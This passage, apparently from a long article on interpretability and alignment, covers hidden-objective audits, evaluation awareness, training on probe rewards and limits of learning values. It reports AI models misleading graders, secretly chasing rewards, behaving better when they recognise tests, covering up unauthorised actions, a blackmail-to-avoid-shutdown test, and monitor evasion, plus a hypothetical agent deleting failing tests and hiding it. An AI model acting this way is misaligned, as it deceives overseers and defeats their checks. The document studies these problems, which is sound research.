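Neither they nor Fraser-Taliente and colleagues carried out such a repair. The audits ended when the agent submitted its report. The closest case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions called the user a native Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian, and before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" still produced a Russian reply. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they found such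 examples when they looked.

In this case a readout led people to data that needed correcting, although the data were example replies, not preferences. An automatic check for replies in a different language from their prompts would also have found them, but someone would have had to think of running it. The researchers' account ends with the discovery, so it doesn't show how much removing the examples would have helped.

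### When the model recognises the test

Testing a repaired policy assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a case where that assumption failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being in a test. The 0% rate was therefore partly due to the model's ability to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

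A model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it may also represent the suspicion without writing it down. To look for this in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's writing in each transcript and generated a description for each token. They counted a transcript as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for conversations with real users.

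Nobody can observe directly whether the model had recognised a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it and watched whether the measurement followed:

- They compared tests with real use. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those the model never voiced any suspicion. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
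- They strengthened or weakened the model's representation of being tested, using a direction in its activations that they had computed without the autoencoder. Measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six tests they tried.
- They made the prompts more realistic. For example, they rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry problem as a message from someone who had just analysed a sample in the lab. Across eleven tests, awareness stayed the same or fell, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

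The second check is the most convincing because it changes the model directly, without changing the prompt. Together, the checks support using the measurement to compare tests. They don't support reading 26% as the share of problems on which the model recognised a test, since that figure depends on the any-of-50 rule. If 0.5% of descriptions mentioned an evaluation by mistake, the rule would count 22% of transcripts as aware. The very low rate for real users shows that such mistakes are rare in ordinary conversation, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam.

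The measurement can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions detected it. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens of a response several thousand tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the voiced suspicion didn't mention it. Finding no suspicion in the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that a model believed a test was real use.

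### Objectives that nobody planted

Researchers plant an objective so that they know when an audit has succeeded, but a planted objective may be unusually easy to find. The Haiku model had read documents that named its objective and explained it in plain English, which gave a verbaliser ready-made words to use. A chat assistant that learned from the polite-or-helpful comparisons would have read no such document. It would write charming replies, and its activations might contain nothing that a verbaliser could describe as an error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

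In one respect, the planted objective was harder to find than an accidental flaw, because the researchers had trained the model to conceal it. An accidental flaw may show up in a few ordinary conversations.

In one of a few unplanned examples, Claude Mythos Preview received a task during training with an instruction not to use macros. It used one anyway and set a variable to indicate that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, though the model's written output never mentioned one. The false claim could be seen without special tools, but the descriptions also suggested a motive, which researchers had no known answer to check against.

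The researchers examined a similar motive in a toy setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and converted the edit into a change in the activations. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the reward affected the answer, but the behaviour was fragile, since it depended on the size of the reward and apparently didn't reproduce on the public version of the model.

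The computation required limits how widely anyone can search for such cases. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. The researchers consider full coverage impractical at roughly that scale. Training is also computationally demanding, and the reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

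If a network's individual neurons have clear meanings, researchers could read them without training a verbaliser. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that most neurons might have clear meanings. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this will give a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could combine with others to form something harmful. A hidden objective could be spread across neurons in this way. Nobody yet knows whether the approach scales to the millions of neurons in current models.

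### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Lindsey wrote that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

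One of Lindsey's reasons is that what models write may reveal less and less about how they reach their answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, and its written reasoning may not contain the answer.

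These reasons explain why the work is needed, but they are not evidence that the tools are reliable enough to do it. Incident investigations also begin only after somebody has recognised a behaviour as wrong. Investigators can then trace the behaviour to faulty data or a faulty reward, as the Russian replies show, but a mild preference for charm over usefulness might never cause an incident.

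## Training a model on signals read from inside a network

An engineer who can read a sign of a problem from a network's activations could use it as a reward during training, without waiting for an incident. The readout then replaces human judgement instead of guiding it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to deal with its own factual errors, using small probes to set its reward. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

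Finding a model's false claims, which researchers call hallucinations, takes a lot of work. Gemma-3-12B-IT, the open Google model in this experiment, makes about 64 checkable claims in a long answer, and a person or a larger model with web search has to look up each one. Earlier research found that a model's activations can carry information about a concept even when the model can't express it in words. If they also carry information about which claims are likely to be false, a probe can read it with very little computation.

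### From a doubtful claim to a reward

Prasad and colleagues used about 20,000 questions requiring long answers on subjects such as biology, law and economics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, read Gemma's answers, marked each checkable claim and searched the web to see whether it had support. The researchers then trained two probes to reproduce Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations. One works token by token to find where each claim begins and ends. The other uses the activations across a whole claim to estimate the probability that the claim is a hallucination.

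Suppose Gemma writes that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910, when she actually won it in 1911. If the estimated probability of an error is above a threshold (0.7 in the final tests), the program opens a separate context and prompts Gemma to reconsider. Gemma can keep the claim, retract it ("I gave 1910 as the year, but I'm not sure of that") or correct it ("It was 1911, not 1910").

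Two more probes score the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. A good retraction identifies the doubtful claim and admits the uncertainty. A good correction also has to supply a specific replacement that is true. Gemini graded sample responses, and the probes learned to predict its grades. The full reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

where the original Gemma judges legibility and relevance by reading the response, as a person would. Retracting is easier to learn than correcting, so the researchers also adjusted the reward to keep the model near a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions.

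In this system, Gemini's labels take the place of human preference data, the probes largely serve as the reward model, and the copy of Gemma in training is the policy. During training, the reward probes read the activations of the original Gemma, with its parameters frozen, as it processes the text the policy writes. The score therefore depends only on the text. If the probes read the policy's own activations instead, training could raise the score by changing those activations without improving the response.

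### Where the 58% comes from

After 360 training steps, the policy produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it ran together with the probes. Out of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers:

- 10 disappeared because the policy itself made fewer false claims.
- 35 disappeared because the program placed corrections and retractions in the answer while the model was still writing it, and the model then made fewer errors in the rest.
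- 13 disappeared because a correction or retraction resolved an error that the model did make.

The program can also save the corrections separately instead of putting them in the text, in which case the fall is 31%. The policy still contributes 10 points, so the corrections must resolve about 21. This is more than the 13 above because earlier corrections no longer prevent later errors, which leaves more errors to correct.

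| Version | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained policy, corrections placed in the text | 58% |
| Trained policy, corrections kept separate | 31% |
| Original model, corrections placed in the text | about the same as 31% |
| Trained policy, no corrections | 10% |

The third row involves no training on the probes' scores. The original Gemma wrote the corrections, and the probes only determined where they were made. So a good part of the benefit comes from telling a model which of its claims to reconsider, and only the 10% would remain if a developer released the policy without its probes.

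The 58% also depends on extra computation when the policy generates text. For each doubtful claim, the policy writes 32 responses, a majority vote decides between retracting and correcting, and the probes pick the highest-scoring response of the winning kind. Using a single response makes the result slightly worse.

A retraction counts as resolving an error, although it leaves the reader without the right answer. The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations that the probes caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. It would therefore be more likely to add a note of doubt to Curie's date than to correct it to "1911".

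The strongest evidence for reading activations comes from a comparison that involved no training. Prasad and colleagues took 256 responses to each hallucination from the original Gemma and chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own written grades from 1 to 10. The probes' choices were correct nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contained a better ranking than its written grades did, which is a reason to use probes instead of relying on the grades.

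They also checked for unwanted changes. The policy averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. With corrections in the text, the average dropped to 59.1, so a little of the 35 points may come from saying less. On ten standard benchmarks, the policy scored within about a point of the original model, except on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the policy's answer better 50.9% of the time. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections in the text made the rest of the answer break down.

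### Cheap rewards, borrowed judgement

Using probes to calculate the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 in computing. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini grade the same responses with web search would have cost $344,064, or about 90 times as much. The comparison apparently leaves out the cost of the Gemini labels needed to create the probes, but that cost is fixed, so the saving still grows with each further step.

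Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools that produced the training labels. If Gemini accepts a wrong date, the probes learn to accept similar dates, the policy is rewarded for writing them, and the final test counts them as successes. The researchers audited the labels by hand and looked for cases where the grading failed, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. Still, the 58% measures agreement with Gemini, and a new set of claims checked by people would be a stronger test.

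All seven authors work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In its funding announcement, *our series b*, Goodfire advertises halving a language model's hallucinations with "interpretability-informed training". The company has a commercial interest in this use of its tools, which doesn't make the result wrong but does make independent replication more important than it would be for a university group.

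Factual accuracy is also an easier target than most values, because anyone can look up a fact such as when Curie won her prize. Prasad and colleagues want to apply the method to sycophancy next, but a web search can't settle whether a reply was too agreeable. The labels would have to come from people, or from another model's prediction of what people think, and the probes would miss whatever those labels left out.

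### The argument against training on a readout

Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, a summary of the company's work, reports that its move towards using interpretability in training has caused considerable debate among safety researchers. They disagree over whether it compromises interpretability as an independent safety tool. The objection can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A readout is an imperfect proxy for the property it stands for.
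2. Training a model to score well on a proxy favours outputs on which the proxy is wrong.
3. A tool can serve as an independent check only if its errors have nothing to do with how the model was trained.
4. Therefore, a tool that supplies the reward may stop working as a check on the result.

The experiment supports premise 1. With corrections placed in the text, 85% of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were hallucinations, but the probes caught only 56% of all hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues emphasise that their probes are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims scored at 0.7 are hallucinations. But calibration is an average over the kind of text it was measured on. If training shifts the policy towards an unusual kind of text, a score of 0.7 may correspond to a quite different proportion of hallucinations.

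How much premise 2 matters depends on how common the proxy's errors are and how intensively the system searches for high scores. Suppose 1% of a model's corrections are false but the probe scores them above every true one. A correction picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of these fakes. The highest-scoring of 32 corrections has a 28% chance (1 − 0.99³²), and the highest-scoring of 256 has a 92% chance. The probe is equally accurate in each case, but a larger pool is more likely to contain a fake.

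In Prasad's tests, the share of successful responses kept rising up to 256 samples, so the probes can't have had a blind spot this large for text from the original model, unless Gemini had the same one. Training is a harder test than sampling because each step makes high-scoring responses more common, and the next step builds on that change.

Premise 3 can cause trouble even if the model evades nothing. Take a model that makes 100 false claims and a probe that catches 56 of them. An engineer penalises every flagged claim until the probe flags none. In the best case, the model has honestly stopped making those 56 errors. The other 44 remain, and the probe can't detect any of them. The training worked, but an engineer who relied on the same probe afterwards would conclude that the model never makes false claims. (Prasad and colleagues didn't train in this way. Their monitoring probes decide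 which claims the model should reconsider, and separate probes supply the reward.)

Training on these signals puts at risk tools that developers might want for catching serious misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking and can run while a model works. A developer could use the same probes to penalise the model during training, but would then need another way to check whether it had stopped cheating or had only stopped producing the signal.

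Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a model trained against a monitor will learn to evade it. In experiments so far, training against detectors has made models honest under some conditions and evasive under others. Evasion is therefore a risk whose size depends on the set-up.

### Freezing the reader

Prasad and colleagues reply that their probes run on a frozen model, and they cite their results as evidence that this works. By Gemini's grading, the policy made fewer errors and handled them better, rather than merely raising its probe scores. They also tested the reward probes on the trained policy's own activations. Responses selected this way were about as successful as those selected using the original model's activations, so training apparently hadn't disturbed what the probes measure, though this comparison used a single training seed. They conclude that learning the behaviour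 was easier for the policy than evading the probe, but say more training might change this.

The main experiments don't include a matching run in which the probes read the policy's activations throughout training, so it is hard to know how much the freezing contributed. Perhaps 360 steps were too few for evasion to appear under either design.

When the language model that the probe reads is frozen, the policy can still earn an undeserved score, but only through the text it writes. The frozen model and a probe that scores replies are then very similar to an ordinary reward model, and reward hacking is a well-known problem with those. Prasad and colleagues argue that their probes are less vulnerable to it, because a large reward model can fit limited data with many different rules, while a very simple probe on existing features can represent fewer.

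This is a reasonable argument for needing fewer labels, but a simple rule can still be the wrong one. The corner rule that Ross and colleagues' networks learned was simple but wrong. If the good corrections in Gemini's sample were also the more specific ones, a simple probe might learn to reward specificity, and the policy would then learn to give exact dates even when they were incorrect.

### Holding a tool back

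Developers can also keep some tools out of training and use them only for checking, as the auditors of the planted objective did. This helps if the held-back tool makes different mistakes from the one that supplies the reward. A second probe trained on the same Gemini labels and activations would probably share many of the first one's errors, so the two could agree on a false correction.

The experiment gives only indirect evidence on this. Prasad and colleagues never rewarded the policy for its scores on the monitoring probes. Those probes still worked on the trained policy's activations, producing the 85% and 56% figures given above. In an earlier validation, the probe that classifies claims had an AUC of 0.94, but that test used the original model's activations and Gemini's own boundaries for each claim. The figures measure different things under different conditions, so comparing them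 can't show whether training weakened the probe.

Checks that don't depend on Gemini would be more convincing. For example, human fact-checkers could look up a random sample of claims. If Nick Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, researchers might also find readouts that don't need a grader's labels. Nobody has shown that these would detect false claims better, though.

An interpretability tool held back from training can also lose its independence gradually. If it gives a bad result, the engineers will change the training and try again. After twenty rounds, the tool has had a large influence on the model, even though its scores never entered the reward.

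### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers can also limit how far the policy moves from the original model, so that it never reaches the strange outputs on which a proxy is most likely to fail. Prasad and colleagues limit the text by multiplying the three parts of the reward, so a response has to do reasonably well on all of them. With invented scores, gibberish that the probe wrongly rates highly might earn 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.05, while an honest retraction earns 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65. But a fluent, relevant and false correction that the probe wrongly rates highly could earn 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.77. All three scores depend on the same frozen Gemma, so the legibility and relevance scores offer little protection against its factual errors.

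After training, the policy's next-token probabilities differed from the original model's, and the difference was 10 to 20% larger on unsupported claims than on supported ones. This suggests that training changed the model somewhat more where it needed changing, but the evidence is weak because results varied a lot between training runs.

Keeping a policy close to the original model works well against gibberish but poorly against plausible falsehoods, because the policy can switch from "It was 1911" to "It was 1912" without moving far by any general measure of distance.

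### Using the readout only to choose questions

Merker's robot used a diagnosis less directly. It identified what its teacher had neglected and asked about that, and the user's answers determined the reward. The difference matters most when the readout is wrong. If the diagnosis wrongly shows that the robot has too little information about the height of the cup, the user answers an unnecessary question, but if a probe supplies the reward and wrongly gives false dates a high score, the policy learns to write them.

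The policy also gets no direct reward for changing a readout that only selects questions. It could gain from the readout's mistakes only by changing which questions people see and then benefiting from their answers. This is a much weaker incentive than a reward on every response.

Some pressure on the model remains, because people act on the signals they read. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The signs therefore affect which models are kept, even though the reward doesn't refer to them. They don't have to come from interpretability tools, but a readout from inside the network could serve the same purpose.

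If 100 training runs would produce 70 sound models, 28 flawed models that the readout detects and 2 flawed models that it misses, a developer who discards every run with a bad readout has a 2 in 72 chance, or 2.8%, of ending up with a hidden flaw. The chance is 2% for a developer who ignores the readout. This small increase is worth accepting because discarding runs also cuts the chance of a detectable flaw from 28% to zero. Discarding more runs doesn't raise the 2.8%, as long as each new run starts in the same way. But if the developer keeps changing the data and the reward until the readout looks clean, she is doing slowly and by hand what training directly on the readout does automatically, and the chance of a hidden flaw can rise above 2.8%.

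If a readout selects the questions, people won't be asked about problems it can't detect, so their judgements will cover the areas where it already works. Adding some randomly chosen questions would reduce this risk with modest extra effort.

Prasad and colleagues suggest that future work could use the probe where it is confident and a more expensive grader for the rest. If one response in ten went to Gemini, the rewards for 300 steps would cost about $38,000 on their figures, roughly a ninth of the full price. Sending the uncertain cases to people instead would be a form of active learning, with the same weakness that nobody would review the cases where the probe is confidently wrong.

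### Goodfire at OpenAI

The question of whether the same tools can both improve a model and check it came up at a much larger scale in November 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Goodfire said the purpose was to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment", according to a statement quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

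Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI with access to internal signals from training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report on Goodfire's announcement. They will concentrate on "model forensics", which means analysing a model's internal computation for known risks and unusual behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

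None of these statements mentions using readouts as rewards. Finding a fault in a training run and telling the engineers about it is closer to what Merker's robot does than to RLFR. But once the engineers have changed a training run because of a readout, a clean result from the same tool is weaker evidence that the run went well. The other three assessors could provide some independent evidence. Apollo Research, for example, will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would be able to detect it.

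The public argument about the programme has mostly been about how much access outside evaluators get. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that they would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and can't read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations credible and welcomes the programme, but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four.

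Goodfire's commercial position is also complicated. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. They talked to Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand why OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches, but didn't reach a deal. IT之家, summarising that report, adds that Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

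A company in that position has good reasons to show that its tools work for both training and checking models. When Goodfire publishes its findings, it should state which of its readouts OpenAI had acted on during training, because good results on those readouts would be weaker evidence.

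## What inspection can and cannot establish about learned values

Even a readout that has never influenced training can mislead an engineer who infers too much from it. She might assume that the learned reward is the same as the person's values, that the network uses every property it represents, or that a model that knows human values will tend to act on them. She might also put too much trust in a feature's name, or treat a clean result as proof that nothing is wrong.

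### Every prompt has its own zero

People who judge replies nearly always compare two replies to the same prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, the zero point can be different for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. In this invented example, two reward models score the same four replies:

| Prompt | Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
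| What is the right dose? | Admits that it doesn't know | 2 | 12 |
| What is the right dose? | Invents a dose | 0 | 10 |
| Tell me a joke | Good joke | 3 | 3 |
| Tell me a joke | Stale joke | 1 | 1 |

In both models the better reply leads by 2 points, which gives a probability of 0.88 that people will choose it. No comparison of replies to the same prompt could favour one model over the other. But someone reading model 2's scores would see that an invented dose earns 10 points and a good joke only 3, and might conclude that people tolerate invented doses. An attribution tool would correctly credit 10 points to the prompt's medical subject, but those points never affect a choice.

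The extra points do no harm while a policy only chooses among replies to a given prompt, just as potential shaping did no harm in the simulated worlds. They matter if a developer uses raw scores to pick training examples from a mixed collection, or lets an agent choose which task to work on. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that rewards are only comparable between items connected by similar training comparisons. One remedy is to collect a different kind of judgement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two "anchor" labels for each reply and proves that, under its model, these determine both the average reward and how much it varies, which comparisons alone can't do.

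### Preferences and mistakes fit the same behaviour

A harder problem is that people don't always choose what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably misjudged how long the paper would take, but a system that assumed she acted as she wanted to could conclude that she enjoys working through the night.

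Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour, and at least three strange pairs always fit it:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
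- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did. Each action they took earns 1 point and any other action earns 0.
- The person gets everything wrong. Each action they took earns −1 and any other earns 0, and the planner always picks the lowest reward.

Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well, with both the values and the planner reversed. Suppose the coffee robot's user picks path A, which scores 10, over path B, which scores 9. A user with the opposite values would score the paths −10 and −9, and would also pick A if their planner always chose the lower score. More observation wouldn't rule out any of these pairs of values and planner, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, it is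 at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The mirror image needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so its program is hardly longer than the original's. The three strange pairs are also short, because each can be built from a program for the behaviour in a few lines. Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for programming languages in which these steps are short.

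They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones because it has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. The sensible explanation is certainly complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program for that behaviour might itself consist of goals, habits and biases. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as any other. The mirror image would still be a problem, because its length depends only on the length of the original.

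### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann think learning values may still be possible, but that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Even a weak assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, rules out the mirror image.

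Shah and colleagues tested how far weak assumptions can go. They simulated people moving around small grids, some of whom were short-sighted, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned the planner from their behaviour, and the program used it to infer what they wanted. The table gives the reward that an agent earned by acting on the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum:

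| Approach | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that people plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume that people are rational apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a nearly perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known goals first | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Shah and colleagues found that assuming people are close to rational, and then letting the data correct that assumption, worked much better than assuming nothing. They still call their findings mixed. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planning program reached 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the neural networks, so the networks' errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

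A more structured approach is to list the likely biases and estimate them together with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) did this for false beliefs and impatience, and found that a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues more optimistically that a correctly modelled bias can reveal more about what a person wants than rational behaviour would. For example, someone who takes a longer route home to avoid a bakery reveals that they like cake and that they would rather not eat it.

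A system can also ask people what they value. Somebody who says they wish they had turned off the television an hour ago has given evidence that watching was a mistake. Using that evidence requires the further assumption that the person is sincere and understands their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann point to research in which the order of the questions changed people's assessments of their own values.

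Reward models for text depend on the same kind of assumption. Engineers base the training objective on the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that people are rational apart from random errors. Someone could identify every feature in the trained network and still be unable to tell that the annotators had made a systematic mistake. Inspection can show which explanation of people's choices a system learned, but evidence that the explanation is right has to come from elsewhere.

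### When people overlook a difference

People are especially likely to overlook something when they compare items. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three items in which most people choose correctly in every comparison, but the fitted reward is still wrong. The items might be chatbot replies, with A the best, B the second best and C the worst. B and C have almost the same wording, so C's error stands out when people see them together. A has a different layout, and few people check it carefully against the others.

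| Pair | Share who choose the better reply |
|---|---|
| A and B | 60% |
| A and C | 60% |
| B and C | 88% |

If each pair gets 100 votes, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 and B wins 40 + 88 = 128. The Bradley-Terry model ranks items by total wins when every pair gets the same number of votes, so it puts B above A. A readout would correctly show that the reward model favours B, but the engineer might wrongly infer that people do too.

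Xing replaces the usual difference in reward with

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

where the default is a tendency to pick an option for reasons unrelated to its value, such as its position on the screen. An even split can mean that two replies are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference. Merker's robot faced the same ambiguity between attention and weight in its demonstrations. Xing proves that if the default and the attention are both unknown, the choices are compatible with any values at all. A cleverly chosen question can't fix this unless people also examine the options more closely.

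Response times can help show how much two options differ. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still very little, and judging angles is much simpler than judging medical advice, but companies that collect preferences often record response times anyway.

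Real votes also show signs of the problem. When Xing analysed 15,001 votes on chatbots, 4.2% of the variation in the results followed a rock-paper-scissors pattern that no single reward can represent, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and it could come from mixing voters with different tastes rather than from inattention. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a result showing that comparisons of two replies can't reveal the mix of preferences among annotators, so researchers would need people to rank three or more replies.

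### Information that a network doesn't use

Even when an engineer only wants to know what the reward model itself rewards, a probe can mislead her because it might succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check, in which researchers give each word a random label and train another probe to predict it. If a politeness probe is right 95% of the time and the random-label probe is right 93% of the time, the politeness probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents politeness.

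A probe that passes this check may still have found information that the network never uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example with networks that process nested brackets. To close brackets correctly, a network needs to track which bracket was opened last. Probes could read that bracket's identity from the network, along with the depth of nesting and a measure of distance. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the last open bracket ruined it.

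*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the representation that corresponded to the objects changed the network's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those parts. In the last layer, probes could read the count from them, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

A probe's weights alone don't reveal which information affects a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for distinguishing true statements from false ones into sparse features. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe often failed to change the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were changed it nearly three times as often, but still in only 17.6% of cases.

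Interventions provide the missing evidence that a system uses a component. If intervening on the component changes the answer, the component has influence, but the change doesn't show what information it carries, since it might just pass on an intermediate signal. Removing an "honesty" direction could also remove hedging if the two overlap. If the answer doesn't change, a backup may have taken over, as in the toy reward network where attribution and intervention disagreed.

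To show that a reward model uses honesty to score replies, an engineer would need several results. Removing the honesty direction from the model's activations should change the scores of replies that differ in honesty, leave the scores of replies that differ only in tone unchanged, and affect scores more than removing a random direction does. The unmodified model should also give lower scores to replies that she has rewritten to be less honest.

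### Knowing that people would disapprove

A policy can also use a representation of human values for purposes that have little to do with following them. Suppose a coding agent could delete a failing test, and a reliable probe finds "the user would disapprove" in its activations. The agent needs a representation like this to predict what an annoyed user would write. The same representation might stop the agent from deleting the test, or it might lead the agent to delete the test and leave the deletion out of its report.

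An engineer could weaken the representation and count how often the agent deletes the test and how often it admits doing so. The three uses predict different results:

| What the representation does | Deletes the test | Admits to deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Only predicts people's words | No change | No change |
| Prevents harm | More often | Depends on other factors |
| Helps to conceal | No change | More often |

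Weakening the representation might also make the agent worse at understanding its instructions, so she should vary the situation as well. If the agent deletes more tests when it has reason to think nobody will check, its restraint depended partly on the risk of being caught. She could also separate disapproval from harm. For example, reporting a serious bug may annoy a user who wants to release the software today. An agent that avoids harm would report it anyway, while one that avoids disapproval might keep quiet. Many agents will probably show a mix of these tendencies.

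Good behaviour on tests isn't enough to establish what values a model has learned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on Anthropic's alignment tests, but partly because it recognised that it was being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the simple method that exposed this. The researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations. Most of the good behaviour remained, which is some evidence that it wasn't only a response to being tested.

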